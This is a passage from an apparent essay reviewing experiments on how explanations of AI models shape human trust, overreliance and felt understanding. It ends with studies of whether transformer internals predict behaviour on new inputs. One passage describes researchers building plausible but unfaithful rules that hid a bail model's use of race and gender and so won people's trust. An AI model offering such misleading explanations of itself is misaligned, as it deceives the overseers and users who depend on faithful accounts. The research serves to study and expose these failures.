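*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. The study recruited 1,626 people and paired them with models about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model correctly classified 42 of the 50 reviews in each set. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short argument for logic questions.

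On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time on their own, 89 per cent with the model's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw the words the answer was based on. On the other tasks too, the model's help improved accuracy, and adding explanations made no significant difference. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. They therefore did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages.

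For the logic questions, the reason is that participants could not tell from an explanation's style whether the answer it supported was right or wrong. The researchers had found no software that could write reasonable explanations, so one of them adapted explanations of the correct answers from a test-preparation book, then wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone and at the same length.

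A general increase in agreement with a model can look like better judgement, because it can make people more accurate even if they get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose explanations raise people's acceptance of a model's answers by five percentage points, whether the answers are right or wrong. If the model is right 84 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, people gain 4.2 points of accuracy by accepting more right answers and lose 0.8 by accepting more wrong ones, a net gain of 3.4 points.

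Bansal and colleagues think earlier research had overlooked this. In the experiments they reviewed, explanations seemed to help, but the model was much more accurate than the people, who would have done even better by always accepting its answer. In one experiment, people working alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake 51 per cent of the time. With the model's answers and explanations they reached 75 per cent, but the model alone scored 87 per cent. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case. All the advice that participants saw was correct, so agreeing more often could only raise their scores.

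It also matters what researchers compare explanations with. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of clinical research, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point improvement, so comparing only the first and last figures would overstate the heat map's effect.

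Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, fit this reading. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with no model, but no better than with the predictions alone. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a later analysis of more than 300 results, in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. An average effect near zero is compatible with explanations helping in some settings and doing harm in others.

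*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect professionals from a model's systematic errors. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulators had suggested they might. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to the medical news site MDedge, 226 saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. They read short accounts of patients and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Some of the models were sound, and others were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

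Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations, and the difference between those two drops could easily be chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations pointed to irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These were clues to the bias, but clinicians who knew how to read an X-ray still didn't benefit significantly from them.

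### The feeling of understanding

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read language models' explanations of their answers and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and they got between 50 and 63 per cent of the multiple-choice exam questions and trivia right. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

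Steyvers and colleagues also reduced the problem by changing how the explanations were worded. A model assigns a probability to its own answer, which users normally don't see. When the wording reflected that probability, with explanations opening with an expression of doubt if it was low, participants became less overconfident and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured participants' confidence in the answers and did not ask whether participants understood how the model worked.

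In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 participants rate six job applicants with help from a system that scored each applicant's suitability. Three of the scores were accurate, and the other three were 40 per cent too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how factors such as grades and English skills had affected each score. The researchers designed the charts for the wrong scores so that participants could spot the error. One showed a heavy penalty for an applicant's final grade and a smaller one for English, although the CV on the same page listed an above-average grade and fluent English.

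People who saw the charts rated their understanding of the system at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for people who didn't. But when the score was wrong, they stayed closer to it than people who had no chart. When the score was right, the charts made little difference. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to help people notice wrong scores. They found the opposite in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs repeating. It is still more worrying than the salad example, because these participants were shown the evidence of the error.

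The most recent of these experiments measured only how people felt. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven examples of the charts and heat maps that experts use to explain models' predictions, on subjects from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each example twice, once alone and once with a plain-language explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanations, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used such charts gained the most. An earlier round with 63 other people and explanations by GPT-4o gave similar results.

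Felt understanding statistically accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point increase in trust. This suggests that people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood the model, but Truss and colleagues can't rule out that something else, such as the wording of the explanations, raised both ratings. The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol asked it to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards reported that heat maps had made inspectors much more accurate, and this example had one of the two largest gains in trust. Some participants may therefore have given higher ratings because the text read like a recommendation.

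Nobody tested whether these participants could predict what the models would do, or whether they would have followed a model's wrong prediction. It is therefore unclear whether their understanding improved. People often overrate how well they understand even everyday devices, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, and Eiband's participants reported understanding an app that had given them no information.

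### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In five experiments with 731 participants, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to. When the maze was hard, people who saw only the suggestion often accepted wrong ones because finding the route themselves took work. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance because people could follow it and see whether it got through. When the maze was easy, the highlighted route made little difference. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to use and how much people earned for a right answer.

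In the research behind the circuit-board example, factory inspectors could also check a suspected fault quickly, by looking at the component highlighted on a heat map and deciding whether it was faulty. According to the text that Truss and colleagues showed their participants, the heat maps raised the inspectors' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and faulty boards, from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent without slowing them down.

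In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, when the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw the words behind its answer did 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. The result for beer reviews was the reverse. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on book reviews unaided. The researchers suggest that participants saw it make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less, but they warn that other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

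The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, because comparing a bar chart with a CV on the same page is not hard. It also matters what the check can show. A highlighted route that runs into a wall shows that the suggested exit is wrong, whereas a heat map that marks an elderly patient's bones shows only that the model based its diagnosis on the wrong evidence. The patient may still have pneumonia, so the clinician has to realise that the model's diagnosis is worth very little and then make their own. Many of the people guessing ages seem to have noticed that the heat map was odd but accepted the model's answer because it sounded about right.

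Suppose a model is right 84 per cent of the time and gives a convincing explanation with 90 per cent of its right answers. If it also does so with 90 per cent of its wrong answers, a convincing explanation is no evidence that an answer is right, and the chance stays at 84 per cent. If it does so with only 30 per cent of its wrong answers, the chance that a convincingly explained answer is right rises to 94 per cent. The arguments for the logic questions were close to the first case by design. A highlighted route is closer to the second, as long as people look at it carefully, and so is wording that reflects a model's uncertainty.

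In some experiments, explanations made people more sceptical. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked people to say whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's help. Some people got bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but weren't faithful to the model. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who got no explanation. Participants mostly relied on their own intuitions, understandably, since anyone can have an opinion about a song. People judging the imaginary mother's meal plan had much less to go on.

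*Contrastive explanations* tell people why a system did one thing rather than another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compares them with full explanations for programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, and contrastive ones led to more trust than full ones. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or too complicated. This seems to conflict with the finding that longer explanations from language models raise confidence, though the programs, explanations and measures all differed. Lower trust is an improvement only when it applies to wrong answers, and the system in this experiment deserved trust, so people who trusted it less because of full explanations were mistaken.

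### Experiments that showed people the mechanism

Nearly all these explanations were about a single answer that people could already see, whereas the inspectors of the sorting network want to predict its answers for lists they haven't tried. None of these researchers showed people a circuit and asked how far they would trust the model on new kinds of input.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, came closest to testing this question. Their model estimated the prices of flats in New York with a simple formula. Some participants could see the whole formula, while others saw the same estimates without it. The two-input version started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another version used eight inputs. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total.

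The researchers tested whether people understood the model by asking them to predict its estimate before they saw it. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those shown the two-part formula predicted most accurately. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people shown the eight-input black box, though this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. But they didn't follow the model's estimates more closely on ordinary flats, where they would have done better to accept them.

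The next flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few people live there, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had the same result. So people who saw the formula were better at predicting the model's answers but worse at noticing this error.

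This fits the distinction between tested inputs and new kinds of input. Participants had learned the formula on ordinary flats, where it worked reasonably well. Knowing the formula let them predict the model's estimate for an unusual flat, but to see that the estimate was wrong they also had to know that a third bathroom adds little value when there is only one bedroom. They surely knew this, but the researchers think the numbers on the screen distracted them from the flat itself.

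Two further experiments support that explanation. In one, 1,000 people priced all the flats themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's errors as well as the other participants did. In the other, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when there was one.

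The participants were members of the public, paid between $1 and $2.50, and the model they saw fitted on one line. An interpretability researcher has much more training and time, but also far more detail to be distracted by, and the experiments don't show which matters more. A visible mechanism can still help someone find a failure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the strange flats by reading the formula, noticing how much it added for each bathroom, and asking what kind of flat would make that amount ridiculous. Their participants saw the same formula, but were asked to price flats rather than look for failures.

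## Experiments on how people judge a whole model from an explanation

Following one of a model's answers is a smaller commitment than deploying the model or trusting it on untested inputs. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliance, which they define as practical dependence on a system that has performed consistently, from trust, which they define as confidence that comes from understanding, familiarity or perceived competence. The inspectors of the sorting network trust it in this sense, because their confidence comes from feeling that they understand it. Psychologists studied this feeling long before researchers began drawing circuit diagrams of language models.

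### Zips, can openers and the illusion of explanatory depth

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote an explanation in which each step caused the next, tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower than they had at the start.

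People's ratings fell less for facts, film plots and recipes, which suggests that being tested didn't simply make them modest. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that later researchers found the same illusion in children and experts.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes. One is that people who can name a device's main parts assume they also know how those parts work. Another is that people can easily tell when they have finished describing a recipe, but not when they have finished explaining a mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour.

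The first cause should worry anyone who reads circuit diagrams, because a diagram is largely a set of named parts. An inspector who reads the labels "compare neighbours" and "swap" may feel they know how the network sorts, without noticing that the diagram doesn't show what makes the rounds of swapping stop.

Training may not remove the illusion. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), the philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues that scientists probably have it too. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that every scientific explanation is incomplete, so an incomplete one isn't automatically an illusion. Scientists do need to be able to find out where their understanding ends, and for this Heck recommends formal models and preregistration (publishing a prediction and an analysis plan before collecting the data). The inspectors could do something similar by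 writing down what they expect the network to do with a list of 200 items before they run it.

### Explanations that satisfy without explaining much

People also misjudge explanations that others give them. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

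The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Novices and students rated bad explanations higher when they included the brain detail, but experts did not. Experts also rated good explanations lower when the detail was included.

The result has held up, though the effect is modest and depends on the audience. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a mild effect in laypeople. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) asked 887 biology and biochemistry students to rate explanations of a single finding from −2 to 2. The brain detail lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's. But when the same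 researchers tested 430 people online with 18 findings, the detail raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise.

A related claim, that pictures of brains are especially persuasive, has less evidence behind it. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little support for it. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, offer one reason why results vary. Their participants found a neuroscience study sound and persuasive when its result agreed with their existing beliefs, but criticised the same study when it didn't.

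Jargon can have the same effect without any neuroscience. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One circular explanation said that crushing candy can produce light because the candy is crushed. People found it more satisfying when it also mentioned colliding "charged leptons". Invented words such as "dryholysis" also increased satisfaction. Adding jargon to a complete explanation, which described each step from cause to effect, did not significantly change satisfaction.

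Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the technical term fills it. The effect shrank when participants tried to answer a follow-up question or write the explanation themselves. Similarly, people feel they understand a zip less well when they have to explain how it works.

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, goes further and argues that the feeling of understanding isn't even positively correlated with the accuracy of an explanation. Trout attributes the feeling largely to overconfidence and hindsight. The physician Galen, for example, presumably had it when he blamed melancholy on black bile. Trout also thinks the feeling is harmful because people who have it stop looking for an explanation.

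The experiments on neuroscience suggest that Trout's claim is slightly too strong, since people at every level of expertise rated real explanations above circular ones. In the online experiment by Väth and colleagues, real explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3. But participants only had to tell an explanation from a restatement, and a detailed account of bubble sort would pass that test even if the network used another method.

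The feeling has also accompanied true explanations. Trout's examples include the physicist Jean Perrin. Measurements of very different phenomena gave matching values, which made Perrin almost certain that molecules exist. The matching values would have been equally good evidence for molecules if he had felt nothing.

### Loan applicants and planted faults

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people using an AI model. Forty people supervised by a moderator and 107 others online played private lenders. They saw 16 loan requests, each with the model's prediction of whether the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each detail, such as a bad credit record, had contributed to that prediction. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 small decision trees.

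Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. The shading explained one applicant at a time, so participants had to work out the model's general behaviour from a handful of cases. That is hard with a random forest, because a detail that matters for one applicant may hardly matter for an applicant who differs in other ways. Chromik and colleagues measured perceived understanding rather than trust, so we can't tell from the experiment whether participants also came to trust the model less.

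These participants were laypeople. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists each use one of two popular tools to examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

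| What there was to notice | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| A false jump in predicted income at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of employer | 1 of 11 |
| The same information about education entered twice | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit current data | 10 of 11 |

The last row concerns a new kind of input, and almost everyone got it right. For that row, the researchers asked directly whether the model would still work on current data, whereas for the others they asked only about the relationship between income and another variable, such as age. So these data scientists knew that a model can fail when conditions change, but it is less clear that they would have raised the issue themselves when looking at a chart.

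Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe the tools' charts, although everyone had a standard tutorial. Many leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to do this. Some participants trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available, which is a reason to think someone has checked the software but not that the model is sound.

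Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group that examined the same data without a tool, so we can't tell whether the tools made people worse at finding faults or helped a little. The study did show that professionals could look at a working explanation, miss most of the problems it could have revealed, and still feel ready to approve the model.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

If someone understands a model, they should be able to predict what it will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this idea to test five kinds of explanation for models that classified text or rows of data. In one version, participants studied a model's answers with explanations, then predicted its answers to new inputs without explanations. In the other, they predicted how its answer would change when the researchers altered an input.

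The explanations clearly improved predictions in only two cases. LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input mattered, helped people predict the behaviour of models that used tabular data. A method that compared the input with typical examples helped them predict how changing an input would affect a model's output. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones helped, so a team that chooses explanations by people's preferences could easily pick useless ones.

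Explanations have helped people reject bad models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who developed LIME, deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and ten students trusted the model. The researchers then showed which parts of each picture the model had used. Afterwards only three students trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures again without the explanations, but the change is large.

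In another of their experiments, online workers looked at explanations of a text classifier's decisions and picked out words that shouldn't have mattered. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this three times, and each time the model did better on new text (described in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*).

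In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on planted clues, including some that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. They then tested explanations that highlight parts of a picture, use concepts, or list influential training examples. None of the three types worked well if the user didn't already know which clue to look for, and the blur was especially hard to find. The highlighting methods also sometimes pointed to a planted clue when the model wasn't using it.

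Two years earlier, Adebayo and other colleagues had asked people to identify defective models from such highlighting. The participants mostly failed, and based their decisions on whether the models' answers looked right.

So an explanation can help people investigate a fault they already suspect or one that the picture makes obvious, but a clean-looking explanation reveals much less about faults nobody has thought of. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report a similar pattern for a tool that describes a text model as a whole. People who used it were better at correcting a significant problem, such as gender bias in a detector of abusive language, than a subtler one, such as when a model trained on reviews of one type of product had to judge reviews of another. The subtler problem is the one that matters when deciding whether to trust a model elsewhere, because it appears only on a new kind of input.

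### Generalising from successes and from written reasoning

People form expectations about a model even if nobody explains it to them. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people do this across 79 kinds of task. Participants learned whether a respondent had answered one question correctly, then judged whether the same respondent would answer a different question correctly. Their judgements were consistent enough for software to predict.

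The language models often didn't fit these expectations. When mistakes were weighted heavily, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them. Suppose people see a weak model fail an arithmetic question, so they give it only 40 easy questions out of 100, and it gets 39 right. They see a strong model pass a difficult test, so they give it all 100, and it gets 92 right. If a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses two, the strong model scores 76 and the weak one 37. If a mistake loses 20 points, the strong model scores −68 and the weak one 19, because people had seen the weak model fail and didn't give it the harder questions.

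Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, and people have had more practice using AI, so the size of the problem has probably changed. But the people in this study took the third and fourth steps of the inspectors' argument. They expected that a person who can do one thing can also do another, and they applied that expectation to a machine.

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that reads like a person thinking aloud. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell how a model uses this text. The researchers identified which earlier steps actually influenced a later one by measuring what happened when the text was different. Participants asked to pick the influential step were right 29.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On the questions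 where participants agreed most, the majority's answer was right only 42 per cent of the time.

We would expect readers to agree with one another without being accurate if they all assumed that the model reasoned as a person would. Each sentence was easy to understand, which made that assumption easy to make. Levy and colleagues tested whether people could follow the influence of one step on another, not whether they trusted the model more as a result. The model also writes the text itself, whereas a circuit diagram describes the model's internal parts. But someone who reads a diagram of familiar operations could make the same mistake by assuming that the operations depend on one another as they would in a person.

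### Does a human-like explanation earn extra trust?

Most of these experiments varied several things at once. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers need to compare explanations that are equally faithful but differ in how humanlike they seem.

Nourani and others (2019) came fairly close to testing this in an experiment with 60 people, which *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises. Participants used an image classifier. Some saw explanations that fitted human logic, and others saw explanations that didn't. The second group significantly underestimated how often the classifier was right, even though they had watched it work.

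The clear effect, then, was that strange explanations lowered people's estimates of the system's accuracy. A human-like explanation may mainly prevent suspicion, which helps when the model is sound but does harm when suspicion would have led someone to run another test. Irrelevant heat maps hardly changed how closely people followed the model when guessing ages from photographs, which seems to contradict this. But those people were deciding what to do with one answer at a time, while Nourani's participants were judging the system's overall accuracy. An odd explanation may lower people's opinion of a model more than it changes what they do with its next answer.

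*EUCA* (2021) describes a study in which Cai and others compared two kinds of example in a drawing game with 1,150 players. Players who saw examples similar to their own drawing felt that they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. Examples that exposed the AI's limits didn't always improve people's opinion of it. A team choosing explanations to increase trust would have a reason to prefer the first kind, although the second may tell users more about where the AI fails.

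In *"How Do I Fool You?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, two inputs that their participants, who knew about criminal justice, considered unacceptable. They wrote sets of rules that closely matched the model's decisions but replaced race and gender with other inputs that correlate with them. Participants who saw the most acceptable-looking rules were nearly ten times as likely to trust the model as those who saw that it used race and gender.

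The participants reasoned sensibly from what they saw, but the rules they were shown matched the model's decisions and not its method. Such rules could also stop matching the decisions when the inputs change. For example, if the rules use postcode in place of race, they will go wrong in a town where the two are unrelated, because the model still uses race. The experiment therefore varied faithfulness along with acceptability, and people preferred an acceptable false explanation to an unacceptable true one.

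These results seem to support Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why Is Plausibility Surprisingly Problematic as an XAI Criterion?*, go further and object to any use of plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. They accept that plausible explanations can increase people's trust in a particular decision, but worry that developers who optimise for plausibility will produce more misleading explanations, and that users will eventually trust the whole system less. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts test and certify what a system does, and leave the study of its internal workings to technical specialists.

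Extra trust in a familiar mechanism might still be justified if networks with familiar mechanisms cope better with new kinds of input. An experiment could test both this assumption and people's judgement. Researchers would need networks that do equally well on the tested inputs, each with an accurate description of its mechanism. Some would use familiar methods, such as adding and carrying, and others would use strange ones, such as adding with waves. In each group, some networks would cope with larger numbers and others wouldn't. Participants would read the descriptions, predict how each network would do on larger numbers, and bet on their predictions. If they bet more on the familiar networks but were no better at picking the ones that coped, familiarity would have increased their trust without improving their judgement.

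Participants in the experiments above saw heat maps, charts, rules, examples and written reasoning rather than circuits or labelled features, so we can apply the results to interpretability researchers only by analogy. The closest match is probably the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues, who had technical training and used real tools. Experience made them more sceptical of nonsense, but it took a question from someone else to get nearly all of them to think about new conditions.

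## Tests of whether internals predict behaviour on new inputs

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a mechanism seen on tested inputs helps predict a model's behaviour on new ones. The researchers trained 270 small transformers, each with one to three layers, to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. The models did equally well on the tested inputs but differed on new ones.

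### Two rules that fit the same strings

A network could judge these strings by counting or by nesting. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule, which is what programmers mean by balanced brackets, also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right.

Take the string `())(` and keep a running total, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket.

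| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The total ends at zero, so the counting rule accepts the string. But the total drops to −1 at the third bracket, which has no opening bracket to match, so the nesting rule rejects the string.

Half of the networks' training strings, such as `(())`, had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were correctly nested. The other half, such as `()))`, met neither condition. A network could therefore get a perfect score either by counting brackets or by checking nesting, and all 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kinds. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings of a kind absent from training, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. A network that counted would accept all of these strings, and one that checked nesting would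 reject them all.

Sixty-six networks accepted every string. Another 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of the strings, but only three of these rejected them all. No one-layer network learned nesting, and two-layer networks showed the strongest tendency to learn it. Chance also mattered a great deal. In the most extreme case, changing only the random starting values or the order of the training examples moved a network's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

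### Signs of nesting on the tested strings

Could anyone have told these networks apart by looking inside them, using only the tested kinds of string? A transformer's attention heads gather information from earlier positions, giving each one a weight. Li and colleagues looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the network outputs its answer. In some heads, the weights distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point from positions where they didn't. In `())(`, such a head would single out the third bracket, which is also where a person checking the string by hand would stop.

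This familiar-looking pattern was a good sign, because 96 per cent of the two- and three-layer networks that had such a head went on to reject most of the new strings. The absence of such a head was less conclusive, because about a third of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had none.

But the researchers could often have predicted just as well without looking inside the networks. They tested predictions on held-back networks using AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Predictions based on the presence of a head scored 0.85, while those based only on the network's size and training settings scored 0.95.

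The heads were more useful when the held-back networks had a combination of depth and weight decay (a training penalty that keeps parameters small) that was absent from the predictor's training data. Predictions from size and settings then scored 0.54, close to guessing, while predictions from the heads scored 0.73. People who inspect a new kind of model are more likely to be in this situation, because they have no record of how similar models turned out.

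Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. One rule for doing this moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and another moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules gave the same questions in training, but for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

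Fifty-nine of the 79 networks had a head that put substantial weight on the main clause's auxiliary. About 76 per cent of those 59 favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85 per cent of all the networks that favoured the rule had such a head. These figures imply that roughly 53 of the 79 networks favoured the rule. Finding the head therefore modestly raised the probability that a network favoured the rule, from about 67 to 76 per cent, while failing to find it lowered that probability to about 40 per cent.

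### Switching the patterns off

Li and colleagues disabled the heads in the bracket networks to see whether nesting suffered. They forced every head to spread its weight evenly over the earlier positions. Average accuracy fell by only 0.6 per cent on the tested strings, but the effects on the new strings were often large and did not all go in the expected direction.

Some heads always favoured the positions where closing brackets were ahead. Networks with these violation-detecting heads became worse at nesting after the ablation, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply the rule. Sign-matching heads, which were much more common, favoured those positions if closing brackets were still ahead at the end of the string, and the other positions if not. The presence of sign-matching heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, but networks with them became better at nesting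 after the ablation, so the heads had been making nesting worse.

That reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by what they did on the new strings. When the researchers classified heads by what they did on the tested strings, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. A quarter of the sign-matching heads changed role on the new strings and consistently favoured the positions where closing brackets were ahead. An inspector who had only the tested strings could not have known which heads would do this.

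Across the networks, the effects of ablation on tested and new strings had a correlation of only 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a problem for anyone who confirms a mechanism by ablating it on tested inputs, as the inspectors of the sorting network did. Li and colleagues suggest that a network may contain spare circuits that compensate for the disabled part on tested inputs but become unreliable on new ones. If so, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the disabled part doesn't matter.

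In the question-forming networks, disabling the heads that predicted the main-clause rule changed how often the networks used it by less than one percentage point. A head can predict a rule's use without causing it. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without supposing that one causes the other. Sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or they may help on the tested strings and malfunction on the new ones.

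Li and colleagues argue that an interpretation which predicts behaviour is valuable even if it fails a causal test. That seems right, but they needed to compare hundreds of networks to establish the link between heads and nesting. A team can't tell from a single large model whether a reassuring pattern usually goes with good behaviour elsewhere.

### A shortcut that appeared only on new inputs

Eighteen of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket and rejected any that began with a closing one. For example, they accepted `())(` and would have rejected `)(()`, although both are badly nested and have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

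These networks can't have relied on this shortcut for the tested strings, because they scored at least 99 per cent. The shortcut would have scored around 75 per cent, since it would have accepted all the good strings, which always start with an opening bracket, but also about half of the bad ones.

The shortcut may be left over from early training. Many one-layer networks seemed to judge strings by the first bracket before they learned to count. Li and colleagues suspect that some of them kept the old circuit and learned to suppress it on the tested strings but not on others. Weight decay tends to remove parts that a network no longer needs, and every one-layer network trained with it ended up counting. The researchers inferred this explanation from the networks' behaviour and did not isolate the old circuit.

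In these networks, one mechanism handled the tested inputs and another handled the rest. An inspector could have described with complete accuracy how the networks processed the tested strings and still have been wrong about the new ones. The inspector might have anticipated the problem by examining copies of the network saved during training, because some of them already showed the shortcut.

### Checking each new input as it arrives

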